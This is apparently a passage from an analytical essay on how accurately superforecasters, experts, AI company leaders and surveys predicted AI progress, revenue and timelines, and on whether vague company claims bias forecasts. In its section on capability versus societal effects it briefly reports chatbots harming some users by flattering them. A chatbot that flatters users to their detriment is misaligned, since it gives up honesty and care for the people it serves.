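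FRI asks everyone on its panel, including superforecasters, the same questions and keeps all the answers. Company leaders choose what to predict and when, and can stay silent about anything that looks doubtful. They also rarely give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them and compare it with the panel's. Todd's ranking therefore compares numerical medians with remarks whose confidence is unclear.

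Todd also has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused Todd of repeating company hype. A finding that the companies were nearly right is a good defence against that criticism. But Todd also lists personal misses, including the 7 percent for mathematics, and anyone can check the panel's forecasts against the benchmark scores.

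The choice of period matters more. When a technology advances faster than expected, the most optimistic group will look most accurate, even if it has no special knowledge. Musk had promised a million robotaxis for 2020. Someone who compared experts' and company leaders' forecasts about driverless cars that year would have advised readers to ignore the leaders.

Todd's rule is also hard to extend to longer forecasts, such as Anthropic's two-year forecast of powerful AI. If leaders' predictions come true up to a year late, powerful AI should arrive between early 2027 and early 2028, but if they take up to three times as long as promised, it could arrive as late as the end of 2030. Six-month predictions can't show which version is right, because one that comes true 12 months late has also taken three times as long as promised.

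### Slow effects on the economy and fast revenue

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says it has not had such effects. The forecasters deserve some credit, since someone who believed the boldest claims about AI agents in 2025 might have expected mass unemployment. But these forecasts were also easy to get right, because predicting no change would have been correct too. Forecasters who expected slow progress would also have given the same answer as those who expected fast progress with slow adoption.

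Use of AI at work grew somewhat faster than forecast. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Public concern was lower than forecast. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem was about a third of what the AI Digest's respondents had expected.

Revenue is where forecasters of almost every kind were too low.

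| Who forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| AI 2027 | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
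| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet known; Todd thinks it may be too high |

These figures are annualised, which means they extend a company's current rate of revenue over a full year. When revenue grows this fast, the annualised figure at the end of a year is much higher than the revenue for that year. Epoch estimates the companies' annualised revenue at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate from there to $30.4 billion, they took in about $15.4 billion during 2025. A respondent who misread the question and forecast total revenue of $16 billion would have been close to that total.

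Epoch doubts that many people made this mistake. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the year's total, and 22 were unclear. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date, which pulled forecasts down. But even someone who had started from the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue actually grew 4.8 times.

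Revenue is a useful check on the benchmark results because companies can't raise it by tuning a model to a public test. It is a poor measure of capability in other ways, since it also depends on prices, marketing and how many businesses are ready to buy.

### One error or many?

Many forecasts were too low, but that alone does not show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. Judging calibration requires many independent questions, and questions about AI tend to be related. If language models improve faster than expected, scores in mathematics, programming and reading all rise, and so does revenue.

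In the tournament, the implied chance of all four AI outcomes happening depends heavily on whether they were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence of bad judgement. If all four depended entirely on how fast language models improved, the other three would happen whenever the least likely one did, and the chance of all four would be 2.3 percent, or about 1 in 43. For the domain experts, the chance would be 1 in 500 if the outcomes were independent and about 1 in 12 if they were completely linked, which is likely enough to happen to good forecasters.

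The truth is between the two extremes. Reading long passages and solving Olympiad problems are different skills, and AI could have mastered one without the other. The superforecasters' error is therefore probably more than bad luck, though the experts' error might be only that.

The same caution applies to good results. The AI Digest's respondents gave 906 valid 80 percent intervals, and about 77 percent of them contained the result. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than 906 independent results would be, because the intervals cover only seven results, all from one year. If AI progress had stalled in January 2025, most of the benchmark intervals would have missed together, and the same people would have looked very overconfident.

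Results from separate periods are more informative, because bad luck becomes a less convincing explanation each time an error recurs. About as many of the AI researchers' 2016 forecasts were too early as too late, and Alexander judged them "just right" overall. A 2023 analysis of Metaculus questions by the foundation Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The tournament's participants did the same between 2022 and 2025, as did most LEAP panellists in 2025 and 2026, when they could already see that earlier forecasts had been too low.

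The dozens of missed questions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only three runs of low forecasts, all from a period when AI progress kept accelerating. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and nearly all of these forecasts were too low, which Todd says explains many of the misses. If progress had slowed instead, the same forecasts would have been too high, and the forecasters who now look most accurate would have made the largest errors.

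## Whether vague claims bias forecasters, and in which direction

Most of the recent forecasts of AI progress were too low, but we can't tell why from the errors alone. Over the same period, company leaders were announcing that AGI was close, often in words that fit several outcomes. Those announcements could have raised forecasts, lowered them or made no difference. There are at least four possible explanations for the low forecasts, and more than one could apply to the same person.

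| Explanation | What forecasters do | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Treat a vague claim as if its strong reading were true, and expect too much | Forecasts rise about as far after a vague claim as after a tested one |
| Distrust | Dismiss all company claims, and expect too little | Forecasts barely move even when a claim has passed an outside test |
| Mixed readings | Give the same words different meanings, so that an average combines separate events | Forecasts agree more once a question defines its terms |
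| Wrong trend | Project past progress at the wrong rate, whatever companies say | People who never saw the claims make errors just as large |

Mixed readings do occur. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found in a 2019 survey that AI researchers' dates for human-level AI depend on how the question is framed. An average of forecasts from people who define AGI differently can also describe an event that none of them forecast. But mixed readings don't consistently bias forecasts in one direction, because the error depends on which meaning the judge adopts. They also can't explain low forecasts of benchmark scores, where everyone answers the same question. To choose among the other three explanations, we need to know how forecasters respond to claims.

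### Experiments and written reasons

No study has isolated the effect of vague claims on forecasts about AI. The closest experiment, in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), has AI models forecast company earnings. A model is given a company's public financial data and told that an independent research group expects disappointing earnings. In an otherwise identical prompt, it is told that the group expects good earnings. The researchers measure how much the model's forecast differs between the two prompts.

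In the paper's simplest case, the ideal weight on the outside estimate is P/(P + ν), where P is the uncertainty that remains after reading the public data and ν is the noise in the estimate, both measured as variances. If P is 4, an estimate with a ν of 4 should get a weight of 0.5, and one with a ν of 36 should get 0.1. If vagueness works like extra noise, a forecaster who mistakes a vague claim for a precise one could move their forecast five times as far as they should. The experiment doesn't test this, because it doesn't vary how vague the source is or what it stands to gain.

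Forecasters' written explanations are weaker evidence, but they concern AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* draws on explanations from a few dozen of the AI Digest's 421 respondents. The median forecast for Cybench, the hacking benchmark, was 20 points too low, partly because many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. These respondents were suspicious of companies, but they expected them to hide capability rather than exaggerate it. Suspicion raised some forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, because respondents thought companies would tune their models to that benchmark.

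According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the vast majority of forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts clearly did not take the leaders at their word, but this doesn't show that they distrusted them. An expert who had never heard the warnings and simply extended a slow trend would have given similar answers. The experts explained their forecasts in writing, producing hundreds of thousands of words in the first surveys alone. Researchers could use these explanations to check whether experts who cite company statements forecast differently from those who don't, although people can be wrong about what changed their minds.

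### Forecasts around major announcements

In April 2022, Metaculus's forecast date for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved six years earlier, to 2036. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, attributed this to several new research papers. Readers pointed out that the number of forecasters had also grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If all 70 newcomers expected AGI very soon, their arrival alone would have moved a simple median to roughly the 38th percentile of the original forecasts.

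The date had already moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10* thought the dates had started falling in December 2021, before the papers came out. When a forecast moves this much, it is easy to find an announcement that seems to explain any given change.

The year 2025 is a better test of whether forecasters believe such claims, because company leaders made unusually bold ones. In January Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Yet over the following year Metaculus's date for general AI moved later, from July 2031 to November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* also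 found dates moving later that year, including Amodei's own. The leaders' claims may have kept the dates from moving even later, but forecasters did not believe them strongly enough to outweigh whatever else they were learning.

Much of what forecasters were learning was technical. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, explains that the new reasoning models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming but not at tasks like booking a flight. Much of the improvement seemed to come from giving models more time to think, and it is expensive to keep increasing that time. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year had not been unusually fast.

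*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) uses the programmer Andrej Karpathy as an example of how opinion reversed within months. Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, but two months later, after trying newer ones, he compared them to a "powerful alien tool". Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the mood about AI has swung somewhat independently of the technology since 2021. But Karpathy changed his mind because he had used a product, not because of an announcement.

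The AI Digest's FrontierMath forecasts rose after OpenAI announced o3's score, which was the clearest response to a single announcement. This counts against blanket distrust of announcements, at least among AI enthusiasts. It reveals little about vague claims, because the score was a specific number. Different people also answered before and after the announcement.

Financial markets also react when companies release AI models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases where Metaculus's forecast date for general AI had moved earlier.

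Investors and forecasters therefore seem to react to some of the same news, but the study can't show which part of it, because a release brings slogans, benchmark scores and a working model at once. The direction of the reaction is also puzzling. In simple economic models, people who expect to become much richer or die soon have less reason to save, so yields should rise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on an earlier version of the study, found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download but fell around releases of closed ones.

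### Simon, Minsky and the case for discounting

The case for discounting optimistic claims usually starts with the founders of AI research. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky was convinced that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 16 years later than his earlier guess.

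Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that later writers had exaggerated the hype, though much of it was real. One example is Simon's remark that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which Muehlhauser dates to 1960, five years earlier than Tetlock and Gardner do. The technical prediction was wrong, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some problem-solving and many face-to-face services.

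Minsky may never have made his most notorious prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, a colleague accused the reporter of inventing quotations, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Other experts were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. The last group was right, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022. The others were too optimistic, but most by much less than the famous quotations suggest. The next AI boom, in the early 1980s, mainly involved expert systems, which were narrow commercial programs, so it provides little evidence about whether people expect human-level AI too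 soon.

Published forecasts are also a poor sample. Of the 65 individual forecasts Muehlhauser examined, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and participants in one series of interviews. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to publish a date. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions that could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. That is a good reason not to defer to experts on AGI dates, but a forecaster can't work out from it how many years to add.

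Simon and Minsky needed research funding but had no AI product to sell. Today's company leaders have a much stronger financial motive. A reader of Todd's March 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, called them "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines, and compared trusting them to trusting tobacco executives about the safety of smoking. Musk's record on self-driving cars supports this view.

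But a motive to exaggerate is only a reason to give a claim less weight. If a chief executive would predict AGI within three years whatever the company's researchers had found, the prediction contains no information, and a forecaster should keep their existing estimate. Hype isn't evidence of slow progress, so an executive's excitement is no reason to lower that estimate.

### What company leaders can see

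Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't. They see models months before release, as OpenAI's leaders did with o3. Sarma and colleagues point out that the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures and code logs, belong to the companies.

This advantage should be greatest for predictions about the next few months, when the relevant models may already exist. That fits Todd's finding that leaders' short-term predictions were only slightly too optimistic. The advantage is a much weaker reason to trust a leader's date for AGI several years away, because nobody has seen the models that will exist then.

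Leaders can also misjudge what they see. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Even an honest, well-placed executive who relied on such impressions could be wrong.

A sensible discount therefore varies from claim to claim. A company's statement about a model it is already testing deserves more weight than its forecast for 2030, and either deserves more weight if it includes a test that outsiders can repeat.

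### Why low benchmark forecasts can't settle the question

The largest recent errors were on exact questions, such as when AI would reach a given score on a named benchmark. Forecasters underestimated progress on these questions, which counts against the view that the main problem is belief in vague claims, since believers should have overestimated it. But the errors don't show that vague claims caused the underestimates by provoking distrust, because a forecaster who had never heard the companies' claims could have made the same forecast as one who dismissed them.

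Forecasters can make large errors even without the influence of company slogans. In a 2021 forecasting contest, superforecasters predicted that the best model would score about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. It scored 50 percent, according to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and had warned that progress would need better algorithms. Someone who trusted that careful technical paper would have made a worse forecast than someone who believed a vague promise of rapid progress.

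Todd's account of his own errors also suggests that he extrapolated from the wrong trend. He expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow, and he underestimated what small gains on a hard benchmark mean. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months. A forecaster who assumes a gain of two points every six months would expect 10 percent after another year and a half, but the score will reach 32 percent if it keeps doubling. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

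Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated the cost of training AI. Experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million, but companies had passed both figures by 2025. One of the newsletter's readers noticed that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion.

The best-supported explanation for the recent underestimates is that forecasters chose the wrong trend, because their own accounts and arithmetic show the mistake. But distrust of AI companies may have influenced which trend they chose. In 2022, someone who thought AI companies were all hype would have had less reason to expect investors to pay for billion-dollar training runs.

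### From a capability error to a risk error

An error about what AI can do affects a risk forecast only to the extent that the forecaster thinks the capability changes the risk. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 2 percent if AI gains a certain capability and 0.5 percent if it doesn't. If the forecaster thinks AI has a 20 percent chance of gaining the capability, the overall risk is 0.8 percent. If that chance should have been 60 percent, the risk should have been 1.4 percent. A threefold error about the capability therefore changes the risk forecast by a factor of only 1.75.

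When AGI arrives matters less for risk over a long period. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel already gives AGI, as the institute defines it, an 80 percent chance of existing before 2100. Raising that to 100 percent would increase the probability by only a quarter. An earlier arrival could still increase the risk by leaving less time to develop safeguards, and it would change what governments should do first.

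In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI's capabilities and its effects on society need separate forecasts. They think benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, at the end of a long causal chain that companies, governments and users can influence. They cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, as strikingly accurate about the technology up to 2026 but not even in the right direction overall about society. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 had not happened, while few expected that chatbots would harm some users by flattering them.

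The chain could be much shorter if AI sped up AI research inside a company before the public had access to the new systems, a scenario Sarma and colleagues describe. Outsiders would see few effects on society until very late, so someone who underestimated capability would probably also underestimate the danger.

People's risk estimates are hard to change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in the 2022 tournament, but neither side materially changed the other's views on existential threats. In a later project, FRI had people who were worried about AI work with sceptics to find short-term questions whose answers might bring their views closer together. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and the answer to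 one of the best questions would be expected to close the gap by only about one point. Clearer capability claims would therefore leave most of that disagreement in place.

### A study that could separate the explanations

An experiment could test all four explanations on the same people:

- The researchers recruit 1,200 experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Each forecasts 20 results that independent testers will publish within six months.
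- A random third of participants then read a vague company announcement about each AI system, another third read an exact one, and the rest read none. The systems are obscure enough that few participants already know about them.
- Half of those who read an announcement learn which company made it. The other half don't learn the source.
- Half of all participants see a chart of past scores.
- In a separate set of questions, half forecast "human-level" performance and half forecast a defined score.
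- Everyone then revises their forecasts.

If distrust is the problem, naming the company should make people ignore exact claims that turn out to be true. If people are choosing the wrong trend, the chart should reduce their errors and the announcements should have little effect. If people interpret "human-level" differently, their forecasts of it should vary more than their forecasts of a defined score. With 400 people in each of the three groups, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two of them, if individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points.

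It is harder to test whether forecasters believe vague claims too readily, because moving a forecast towards a vague claim is not always a mistake. Researchers would first have to collect several hundred old announcements and check how often the strong reading was true. They could then calculate how far a new announcement should move a forecast and compare that with how far people moved theirs. They would need to repeat the study over several years, since a single period of fast progress would favour forecasters who believed the strong reading.
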